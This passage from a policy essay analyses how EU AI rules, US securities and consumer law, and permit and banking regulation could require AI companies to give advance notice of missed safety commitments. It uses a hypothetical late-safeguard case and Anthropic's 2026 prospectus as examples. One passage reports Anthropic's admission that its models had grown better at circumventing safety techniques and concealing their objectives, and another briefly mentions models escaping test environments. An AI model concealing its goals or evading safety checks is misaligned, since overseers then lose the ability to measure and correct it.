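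Measure 1.4 mentions neither the assessment nor the remediation plan, so a company that foresees a failure, records it and plans for it does not have to report any of this as long as it leaves the framework unchanged. The AI Office can still ask for this information, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk management so that they can prove adherence on request, which should include the assessment and plan. However, an official would need some reason to suspect a problem in order to ask at the right time.

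### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 gives officials one such reason. A company's framework must divide risks into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. For each risk with tiers, the framework must also include an estimate of when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there is always a further tier to forecast.

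The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company could estimate a 20% chance of passing its current cyber tier by the end of March, 60% by the end of June and 90% by the end of the year. An official could see from these figures that the company will probably need the next tier's safeguards by the end of June, and could ask in March how work on them was going.

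The forecast covers only the capability. In the example with the late hardware, the AI Office would receive the testing team's estimate under Measure 1.1 but not the security team's, and an official needs both to calculate the chance of a deviation. The Code could also have required an estimate of when each safeguard will be ready, which companies presumably already make to plan their launches.

Signatories may also take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates" that they produce with other providers. Pooling lets a company contribute to a shared forecast without revealing its own product plans. But suppose five companies pool their estimates and the median date is December, while one company's own test results suggest June. If that company gave December as its own estimate, the AI Office would expect to have six more months than it had. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory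 estimates when it will itself have such a model, so a pooled figure can inform that estimate but shouldn't replace it.

A recital, one of the introductory statements that guide how to read the Code, states that information about future developments and business activities submitted to the AI Office "will be understood as subject to change". A company that forecasts that it will reach the tier in June but reaches it in April has therefore not misled anyone merely by being wrong. Without this understanding, its lawyers might advise it to submit the widest range of dates it could defend. SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid discussing their expectations, and the recital removes part of that reason, at least in dealings with the AI Office.

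It also makes the information easier to disown. A company could submit an optimistic plan, abandon it and then say everyone knew plans could change. The recital should not protect a company that no longer believed the plan when it submitted it, but proving this would require internal documents. Another recital provides that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Code offers no similar assurance to a company that reports an expected failure. Companies probably need more encouragement to report expected failures, since these forecasts usually stay inside the company, while a serious incident may become public anyway.

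### A safeguard that will not be ready for June

Suppose a company promises in its framework that any model above its cyber tier will launch with a monitor that can block dangerous requests as they arrive. The company plans to release such a model on 15 June 2027. In March it learns that the monitor won't work until August.

| Date (2027) | What the company does | What the AI Office must receive |
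|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The safeguards team concludes that the monitor will be two months late | Nothing |
| 9 April | The company finishes its framework assessment and a remediation plan | Nothing, unless it asks |
| 18 May | The board approves an amendment: until August, staff will review suspicious requests within a day | Nothing yet |
| 25 May | The five business days end | The amended framework, with a changelog |
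| 15 June | The company releases the model | A Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards |

The AI Office learns of the change 71 days after the company foresaw the problem and 21 days before the release. That gives the AI Office enough time to ask why a one-day delay is safe when an automated attack may take minutes, and perhaps to have the company restrict access, but probably not enough for an independent test of the substitute. If the board had waited until 15 June to approve the amendment, the AI Office might not have received it until 22 June.

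The company could instead postpone the release to August. It would then keep its promise and would not have to tell the AI Office about the problem, which seems right. Or it could leave the clause unchanged and release the model in June without the monitor. It would have no amendment to send, so the AI Office's first sign of the problem would be the Model Report, which must describe all the safeguards in place. An official could compare the report with the framework and notice that the monitor was missing.

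If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, which in this case means by 6 July. It must supply an interim report without delay, but that report needs to contain only its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, not the list of safeguards. Such a company could therefore know in March that it would breach its framework and still leave officials without the full list for three weeks after the release.

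Sometimes the AI Office would learn of the delay earlier because a scheduled report happened to fall due. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months if those models have changed, and a report must outline the new safeguards they intend to use on future versions and more advanced models. If an update fell due on 30 April, the company would have to describe its plans for the monitor while knowing that the monitor would be late. Listing the monitor without mentioning the delay would mislead the AI Office, and leaving it out might prompt a question from the office.

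The public would probably learn less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no date for publication and doesn't require companies to publish assessments or remediation plans. CSET criticised these limits for reducing outside scrutiny. A company also covered by SB 53 would have to publish a material amendment to its Californian framework within 30 days, but customers could still sign contracts in April without knowing the monitor was late.

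### Whether companies have used the rule

No public example of an early assessment or remediation plan under Measure 1.3 is known. This is only weak evidence that companies ignore the rule, because a company that followed it perfectly would produce only internal documents. A model framework that METR (2025) derived from the Code shows how a company could write the rule into its own framework, with separate sections on what triggers an assessment and what the assessment contains.

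The AI Office has used its new powers mostly to ask about subjects other than expected non-adherence. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring models after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office questioned both companies about incidents from the summer because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. None of these accounts mentions a request for a framework assessment.

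In July 2026, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office discussed clauses that let a company deviate from its safety framework when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. OpenAI's adjustment clause is one example. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The discussion did not commit companies to telling the AI Office before they use one.

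The AI Act may be harder to apply to deviations in internal use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code directs signatories to consider models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. A missing safeguard for internal use, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, could therefore require an assessment under the Code even if the Commission's legal power to punish the company were uncertain.

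Staffing also limits how much the AI Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100 people. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report a plan the company had not disclosed.

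A small team could check whether companies follow Measure 1.3. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and released new models in November 2025, so under the 12-month limit each should have completed at least one assessment by the end of November 2026. The AI Office could ask for those assessments and compare the risks of non-adherence listed in them with what the companies did next.

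## Securities law and Anthropic's prospectus

American courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares, have spent decades deciding when a company must tell investors about a problem it foresees, much longer than AI law has dealt with such problems. These rules became relevant to safety frameworks in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

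### Silence and half-truths

The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. It creates no general duty to disclose. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading".

The Supreme Court considered how far this principle extends in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap on sulphur in ship fuel, effective in 2020, that threatened demand for this oil. According to the investor who later sued, Macquarie never discussed the cap in its public filings. In February 2018 the company announced that customers were contracting for less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. The investor argued that SEC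 rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that omitting required information does not in itself violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The investor also had to identify something Macquarie had said that the omission turned into a half-truth. The Court's example of a half-truth was a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert.

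A company that expects to launch a model without a promised safeguard can often keep quiet about the omission without committing fraud. But if the chief executive tells investors that the model will launch "with our full set of protections", she has to disclose that expectation or risk a lawsuit. This risk gives companies a reason to say nothing, and SB 53 gives them a similar one.

But a company selling shares to the public faces a stricter rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, omits a material fact that SEC rules require. They don't have to identify a half-truth or prove that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC can also act against a listed company that omits required information from its later reports. Anthropic was therefore more exposed to investor lawsuits over omissions in its November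 prospectus than it will be over omissions in its annual reports.

It is uncertain whether investors can sue over statements in a published safety framework. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he publicly promoted. The judges considered the code aspirational, not a claim that everyone was obeying it. A company could make the same argument about much of a safety framework, especially goals it expressly calls non-binding. A promise to finish an outside test before release is more specific and harder to dismiss as an aspiration. Even then, courts disagree about whether a company must update a promise that was sincere when made.

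### Trends that are reasonably likely

Listed companies have some specific duties to discuss the future. Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires management to describe known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue, income or access to cash. Under SEC guidance from 1989, management first asks whether an event is reasonably likely to happen. If it can't rule that out, it must assume the event will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

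The SEC has explained that "reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not". In the earlier example of the late security hardware, the company's chance of missing its commitment was 42% in April 2027 and 70% by 20 May. The April forecast would probably be enough under Item 303 if the financial effect were large, whereas a strict reading of the European Code would not require the company to start an assessment until May. The engineer's doubt in March would not count under Item 303 until it reached management, because the rule covers only what management knows.

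A quarterly report could give the public much more notice. A large listed company has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file, so its first-quarter report would be due on 10 May. Investors and anyone else who read it would learn of the problem 114 days before the planned launch, compared with five days in the original example.

Whether the effect is material depends on how a reasonable investor would see it. *Basic* concerned a company that publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and then announced one. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on "the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its anticipated magnitude. A small chance of a very large event can therefore be material. The Court also rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed on price and structure. It directed judges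 to assess how likely the deal was from evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers.

Near-final drafts of Anthropic's version 3.0 circulated for about three months before the board approved the end of the pause commitment. Under *Basic*, the planned change could have been material even before the board voted. But materiality alone does not create a duty to speak, and Anthropic was then a private company with no quarterly reports to which Item 303 could apply. Some securities rules do apply to private companies, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

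### When keeping a promise costs more than breaking it

Suppose the company in the hardware example has $4 billion in quarterly revenue. If it keeps its promise and postpones the launch by three months, it loses $900 million, or 22.5% of a quarter's revenue. In April it has a 42% chance of facing this choice, so the expected loss is $378 million. Both the chance and the amount are large enough that Item 303 would require management to discuss the possible delay.

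Now suppose the executives plan to launch on time without the security standard if the hardware is late. They expect to install the hardware within 120 days and to lose no revenue from the launch. Their expected costs if they go ahead are:

- $1 million for a Californian penalty.
- $2 million for lost contracts, from a 10% chance of losing customers worth $20 million.
- $1.8 million for lawsuits. The weaker security raises the chance of a catastrophic attack using stolen weights from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, and such an attack would cost the company $2 billion in damages.

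The attack would also do $50 billion of harm to other people. An additional chance of 9 in 10,000 adds $45 million in expected harm, more than nine times what the company expects to pay.

| | Postpone the launch | Launch without the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $900 million | $4.8 million |
| Share of a quarter's revenue | 22.5% | 0.12% |
| Added expected harm to other people | None | $45 million |
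| Does Item 303 require disclosure? | Yes | Probably not |

The company has to warn investors if it intends to keep its safety commitment, but probably doesn't have to if it intends to drop it. Even if the attack destroyed the whole company, valued at $200 billion for this estimate, the added expected loss would be $180 million, or 0.09% of its value.

Courts do not decide materiality by arithmetic alone, and SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a simple percentage test. A small sum can matter to investors if, for example, it conceals unlawful conduct. A deviation might also be material for a company whose customers chose it for its safety, because its discovery could cost the company far more than the immediate contracts. But as a company grows, any fixed cost becomes a smaller share of its revenue, even though the harm to other people stays the same. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3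 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $900 million delay would have been about 5% of that, and the $4.8 million deviation about 0.03%.

### Risks that have already happened

Companies list the dangers to their business in a section called "risk factors". They usually say that an event could happen and might hurt sales, which is misleading if the event has already happened.

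In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to the investors' complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would bring regulatory scrutiny. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its risk factors that such failures might occur. It then filed two quarterly reports stating that those risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the central claims proceed because a warning that something might happen can mislead readers when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

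The same court extended this reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The company argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it wrote the warning. The judges thought the warning could still mislead investors into assuming that no such misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling. Both appeals court decisions concerned whether the investors' allegations were strong enough to proceed, so neither established fraud. Some other courts have taken a narrower view of when risk factors can mislead investors.

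In April, the company in the hardware example has only a forecast of a 70% chance of failure, so it could warn that it "may be unable" to meet its security standard. On 20 May the executives decide to keep the launch date and change the clause. If the company repeated that warning in June, it would be presenting a decision already made as a possibility. Under the reasoning in *Alphabet*, the company would then have a strong reason to disclose the decision if it was material to investors, nearly three months before the new clause appeared on its website.

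### The notice a company files when it is late

Under securities law, a company that can't file its annual or quarterly report on time must submit Form 12b-25 no later than one business day after the due date and explain the delay in reasonable detail. If avoiding the delay would have required unreasonable effort or expense, the company gets another 15 calendar days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one. The SEC treats a report filed within that period as on time.

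In the form, a company formally admits that it has missed a duty. It must also state whether it anticipates a significant change in its results from the same period a year earlier and, if so, explain the change. In 2021 the SEC fined eight companies that had filed the form without revealing that they expected to correct earlier accounts. The penalties were only $25,000 or $50,000 each, but they showed that the SEC enforces the form's disclosure requirements.

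A similar rule would have helped when xAI missed its deadline of Saturday 10 May 2025. xAI would have had to file a notice giving its reasons by Monday 12 May, and a 15-day extension would have ended on 25 May. xAI published its framework on 20 August. The form still wouldn't give advance notice, since a company can file it after the due date. It also depends on a fixed date, which many safety commitments lack.

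Listed companies file Form 8-K to report important events between regular reports, usually within four business days of the event. These events include material cybersecurity incidents, bankruptcy and the departure of senior executives. No item on the form requires a company to report that it has missed or expects to miss a safety commitment.

### Protection for honest forecasts

If a company announces an expected failure that does not happen, investors who sold their shares because of the warning may sue. Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 that protects many forecasts from private lawsuits. A listed company can use it by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make the statement wrong. Even if the company gives no such warnings, an investor must prove that it knew the forecast was false or misleading.

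Suppose a listed company writes in its annual report that it expects to miss the September date for its security standard, but that its supplier may deliver early. If the hardware arrives in July, the American safe harbour for forecasts makes it difficult for investors to sue. The European Code's recital on changing plans gives a similar assurance. However, the American safe harbour does not protect false descriptions of present facts. A company that already knows the hardware is two months late cannot rely on it by forecasting only that it "may" face delays. The safe harbour also does not apply when the SEC brings a case. The statute expressly creates no duty to update a forecast.

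The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover those made in connection with an initial public offering. Congress did not want to protect optimistic projections from companies about which investors had little information. Courts can protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings under the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, but this protection is less certain than the statute's. A company in Anthropic's position therefore had the weakest protection for its forecasts while under the strictest duty to include required facts. This encourages companies to write long, cautious risk sections.

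### What Anthropic told investors about its safeguards

The risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus was exceptionally long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages.

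One of these risks relates closely to advance notice. Ortutay reports that Anthropic said its models could develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation. The warning doesn't specify which safeguards may fall behind, for which models or by how long. Anthropic could have written the same warning in 2023, and any of its competitors could use it today. The warning would also be misleading if, by the time the prospectus took effect, Anthropic had already launched a model without a safeguard it considered adequate.

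Anthropic was more direct about failures that had already occurred. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This wording avoids the mistake that Alphabet's investors alleged. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

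That second admission is useful to anyone assessing the company's framework, because if Anthropic becomes less able to measure alignment, it will also become less able to support the claims in its Risk Reports. A regulator could ask which measurements had become less reliable and what the company planned to use instead, since the risk factor doesn't include those details.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic had understated the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it had played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. The passage quoted by ABC News fits this description, since it begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic had to discuss its dangers and attract investors in the same document, and this wording allowed it to report the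 concerns without saying whether its leaders shared them.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic was more specific about how quickly AI was accelerating its own research, and it changed the text twice in 15 days. The relevant threshold, set out in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three filings.

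| Date (2026) | What Anthropic wrote | Days before trading began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it has occurred | 24 |
| 2 November | It has "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold | 17 |
| 10 November | It has determined that it has met the threshold | 9 |

The change between the first two versions closely matches the *Alphabet* rule. On 26 October, Anthropic described late detection as something that might happen. A week later, it acknowledged that this had already happened. The public does not know who asked for the change or why. Readers could learn from the second version, but not the first, that the company's monitoring had once missed something important.

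The warning on 2 November also gave advance notice that a condition in the policy might soon be met. According to Rijo, Anthropic based it on internal estimates and expectations for future models. The warning named the policy and the definition and gave rough timing. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Few companies have given the public such a specific warning about their own safety thresholds.

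Anthropic said on 10 November that it based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this, and Zinner gives a good reason why it should. Much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators such as benchmark trends, which show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

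The determination was also a change from Anthropic's published position. In its August Risk Report, the company had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, thought this figure understated the acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that this can be consistent with the next day's filing, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the expected pace of research. Someone who read only the system card would still have been incompletely informed.

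Readers could not check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected, or when. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. Anthropic did disclose the most important fact of this kind, that its conclusion depended on expectations. But it withheld the forecasts themselves, so an investor would struggle to tell whether it expected a doubling with 55% or 95% probability.

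Neither November statement gave notice of an anticipated deviation. Anthropic disclosed that it expected to meet a threshold, as it had warned in February about its earlier AI R&D-4 threshold. It did not state whether the measures it had planned for that point were ready. These include the central record of critical AI development listed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more jailbreaks than outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes do. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

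To give notice of a deviation, Anthropic's statement would have had to say when each planned measure was likely to be completed. For example, it could have said that the recording system covered 60% of the company's critical research and would probably not cover the rest before March. If everything was on schedule, it could have said so. Readers know that the company has reached the point for which it made the plans, but not whether it expects to carry them out.

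Investors may also have read the statement very differently from safety researchers. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An acceleration that triggers safety measures could therefore be good news for shareholders. Item 303 covers favourable trends as well as unfavourable ones, so the acceleration can be material whether it helps or hurts the business. Nine days after the announcement, the shares opened 34% above their offer price. Many things affect a first day's trading, but the threshold evidently did not deter buyers.

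### Warnings that bind no one

A risk factor does not commit the company to doing anything about the risk. Once Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures may not keep up with its models, it can let those measures fall behind and cite the warning if an investor sues. The general warning may therefore even make a deviation safer for the company. Its framework could accurately promise a safeguard while its prospectus accurately warned that the safeguard might not arrive, leaving the company free to decide later whether to provide it.

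Lawyers also have reasons to keep such warnings broad. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A precise account of an expected failure would help a future plaintiff more than a general admission that safeguards are imperfect.

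The objection is correct about obligation, but the November filings show that the process can still lead a company to disclose information. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it from a document written for prospective investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company was raising a record $81.3 billion, so an important omission could have led to very large claims under section 11. Anthropic had no comparable legal reason to put the same sentence on its policy page.

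This pressure decreases after the offering. Anthropic's first annual report should be due at the end of March 2027, and quarterly reports will follow. Item 303 will apply to all of them, but under *Macquarie* an investor who sues for fraud over an undisclosed trend will also need to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harm a company's products could do to people who do not own its shares. He argues that the prospectus mentions harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. With Oxfam, he compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which the prospectus omits. He wants the new statement to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

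His proposal does not mention safety frameworks, but it could fix the problem in the cheap deviation example. If the test were importance to the public, the company would have to disclose the $45 million in added expected harm even though its own cost was only $4.8 million. The statement would also need a rule on timing, since an annual account of harms could appear months after the company missed a safeguard.

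Anthropic's legal form could provide a basis for such a document. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware requires such companies to report to shareholders on this at least every two years. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

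The people at risk could not enforce this duty themselves. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that would be about 24,100 shares. A group of concerned shareholders could own that many, but they would be suing as owners, and Delaware law gives directors considerable freedom in balancing the different interests. A Public Risk Statement would therefore need its own regulator or a right for affected people to sue. Chakravorti's proposal does not depend on Anthropic having either today.

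### Deceptive safety claims to customers

Consumer-protection law applies a different test of materiality. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's policy since 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent or an effect on the share price. A bank that chose an AI supplier because of the supplier's security might care very much about a missing safeguard that cost the supplier only $4.8 million.

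The FTC has long dealt with companies that publish promises and then change them. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one, and that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its promise to notify them of the change. Gateway settled. A company that weakened a safety framework without warning its existing customers might face a similar argument, although AI customers don't hand over anything quite like the personal data that Gateway's customers did.

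Complete silence is harder to challenge as deception. In its 1984 decision on International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning fuel on their operators, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions and found the company's failure to warn unfair but not deceptive. The failure was unfair because it caused serious injuries that users could not reasonably have avoided. Unfairness comes closer than Rule 10b-5 to a duty to warn of a known danger. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers and that the benefits do not outweigh it. It would be difficult to prove that a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe meets this test, and many of the victims might never have been customers.

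In 2026 the FTC began examining AI companies' safety practices under these powers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had opened its inquiry that summer, looking for possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios). Anthropic said the inquiry could impose significant costs and lead it to change how it designs its models.

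No resulting charges against either company are known. But subpoenas can give the FTC access to internal forecasts, which customers and most investors lack. If the FTC finds that a safety team expected in April to miss a safeguard, it can compare that forecast with what the company told customers in May. The FTC generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first violation of section 5, so its most likely remedy would be an order controlling the company's future claims. The order could require the company to notify customers before it weakens a safety commitment, and the FTC could seek penalties if the company then failed to do so.

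## Permits and banking rules that require warning before a breach

An FTC order to warn customers would be new for an AI company, but regulators in other industries have long had rules about anticipated breaches. An American factory must tell its regulator about planned changes that may cause it to violate its water permit. A British bank must report serious problems that may occur in the foreseeable future. An American nuclear plant that is about to breach its licence can ask the regulator not to enforce a rule for a few hours or days.

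| | Water discharge permits (US) | Financial firms (UK) | Nuclear plants (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned change to the facility or its activity | A serious problem or a significant breach of a rule | An unexpected, temporary departure from the licence |
| Degree of belief | The change "may result" in noncompliance | Information "reasonably suggests" that the event may occur | The plant expects to miss a time limit |
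| Recipient | The permitting agency, usually a state's | The Financial Conduct Authority | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Deadline | In advance, with no set number of days | Immediately | Before the violation begins |
| Does notice excuse the breach? | No | No, though cooperation can reduce a penalty | The regulator may hold off for a set period, but can still punish the cause |
| Cost of silence | Daily penalties or loss of the permit | Fines or loss of authorisation | The plant must shut down on time or violate its licence |

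### Water permits and planned changes

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollutants into American waters, and the permit usually sets numerical limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR §122.41 Conditions applicable to all permits* includes an "anticipated noncompliance" condition, which requires the permit holder to give advance notice of any planned change that "may result in noncompliance". The Environmental Protection Agency's manual for permit writers (EPA, 2015) paraphrases this as a change that "could" have that result. A factory must therefore give notice of such a change even if it thinks it will probably stay within its limits.

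But this condition covers only planned changes. Suppose an engineer notices that an old filter is wearing out and will probably fail by autumn. Nobody planned the failure, so this condition does not require notice. If a manager schedules a new production line that might overload the same filter, the factory has to tell the agency before the line starts.

In the earlier example of the AI company, the late delivery of security hardware resembles the worn filter, but the launch of a new model is a planned change in what the company does. Under a similar condition, notice would arguably have been due on 14 April, when the forecasts implied a 42% chance of a deviation, and certainly by 20 May, when the executives decided to launch anyway.

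Under the May 2025 wording reproduced by CustomsMobile, a notification of anticipated noncompliance "does not stay any permit condition", so the factory must still follow the permit after giving notice. It cannot defend a breach by arguing that it would have had to halt or reduce production to comply. An AI company under such a permit could not excuse a breach by arguing, as Karnofsky did about Anthropic, that it should not pause alone. It would have to ask the agency to change the permit and keep to the old terms until the agency agreed.

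A factory that fails to give notice violates its permit, even if the planned change turns out to be harmless. The 1987 amendments to the Clean Water Act set civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled that figure. People who knowingly violate a permit can go to prison for up to three years, and the agency can terminate the permit.

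The rules are stricter for a "bypass", in which a plant deliberately diverts waste around part of its treatment system. A plant that knows it will need a bypass must give notice at least ten days ahead if possible. If the bypass would exceed the permit's limits, the agency can punish the plant unless the bypass was unavoidable to prevent death, injury or severe property damage (which excludes losses from production delays), no feasible alternative existed, and the plant gave the required notice. A plant that meets the first two conditions can therefore still be punished if it did not give notice.

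Another rule covers dangers that were not anticipated when the permit was written. Manufacturers must notify the agency as soon as they "know or have reason to believe" that an activity will regularly discharge a toxic pollutant not limited by the permit at levels above a set concentration, which for many substances is 100 micrograms per litre. The equivalent in AI would be a duty to report an expected dangerous ability that the company's framework does not mention.

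### What British financial firms must tell their regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Its rule on serious problems does not require anyone to have planned anything. Under rule 15.3.1R in the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, a firm must notify the regulator immediately when it has information which "reasonably suggests" that certain events have occurred or "may occur in the foreseeable future". These events are:

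- failing the basic conditions for being authorised to do business
- anything that could significantly damage the firm's reputation
- anything that could stop it serving customers adequately and cause one of them serious harm
- anything that could have serious financial consequences for other firms or the British financial system.

This wording is at least two decades old, since the PRA Rulebook has it in a version from July 2005.

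The FCA tells firms to consider both how likely an event is and how severe the outcome would be, without setting a minimum probability. A 5% chance that a bank will be unable to return its customers' deposits would surely be reportable, while a 60% chance that some account statements will arrive a day late would not. American securities law has a similar test of probability and size, but it is based on what matters to investors. Under the British rule, harm to customers and other firms also counts, so a firm may have to report a problem that costs it very little.

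A related rule, 15.3.11R, is closer to the case of a missed safety commitment. It requires a firm to report a significant breach of the FCA's rules, again as soon as it has information reasonably suggesting that the breach may occur. The report should identify the rule, describe the circumstances and explain what the firm will do to fix or prevent the breach. Whether a breach is significant depends on the possible losses, how often it happens, what it implies about the firm's controls and whether the firm was slow to find or correct it.

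These rules would probably have required the company to report the late hardware on 14 April, 140 days before the launch. The engineer's doubt on 3 March might have been enough to require a report if the consequences of stolen model weights were severe. The company couldn't have waited for its executives to decide what to do before reporting.

Principle 11 underlies both rules. It requires firms to be open with their regulators and to disclose anything of which the FCA "would reasonably expect notice". The FCA expects a firm to discuss relevant matters early, "before making any internal or external commitments". If a similar principle had applied to Anthropic in 2025, the company would have had to discuss the end of its pause commitment with a regulator while staff were still reading drafts. The regulator could have heard the arguments for the change before the board approved it, without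 Anthropic having to publish every proposal.

This standard is broad enough to leave firms unsure what to report. FCA guidance dated 1 June 2026 adds some numerical thresholds, asking firms to report, for example, circumstances that may harm at least 40% of a product's customers or lead to compensation payments of £10 million or more.

The best-known penalty for failing to give advance notice under Principle 11 came from the FCA's predecessor. In early 2010 the insurer Prudential was planning to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer, and the regulator learned of the plan only after it had leaked to the press. In 2013 the regulator fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million and publicly censured the group's chief executive. The penalty was for withholding the plan, even though the purchase had collapsed by then.

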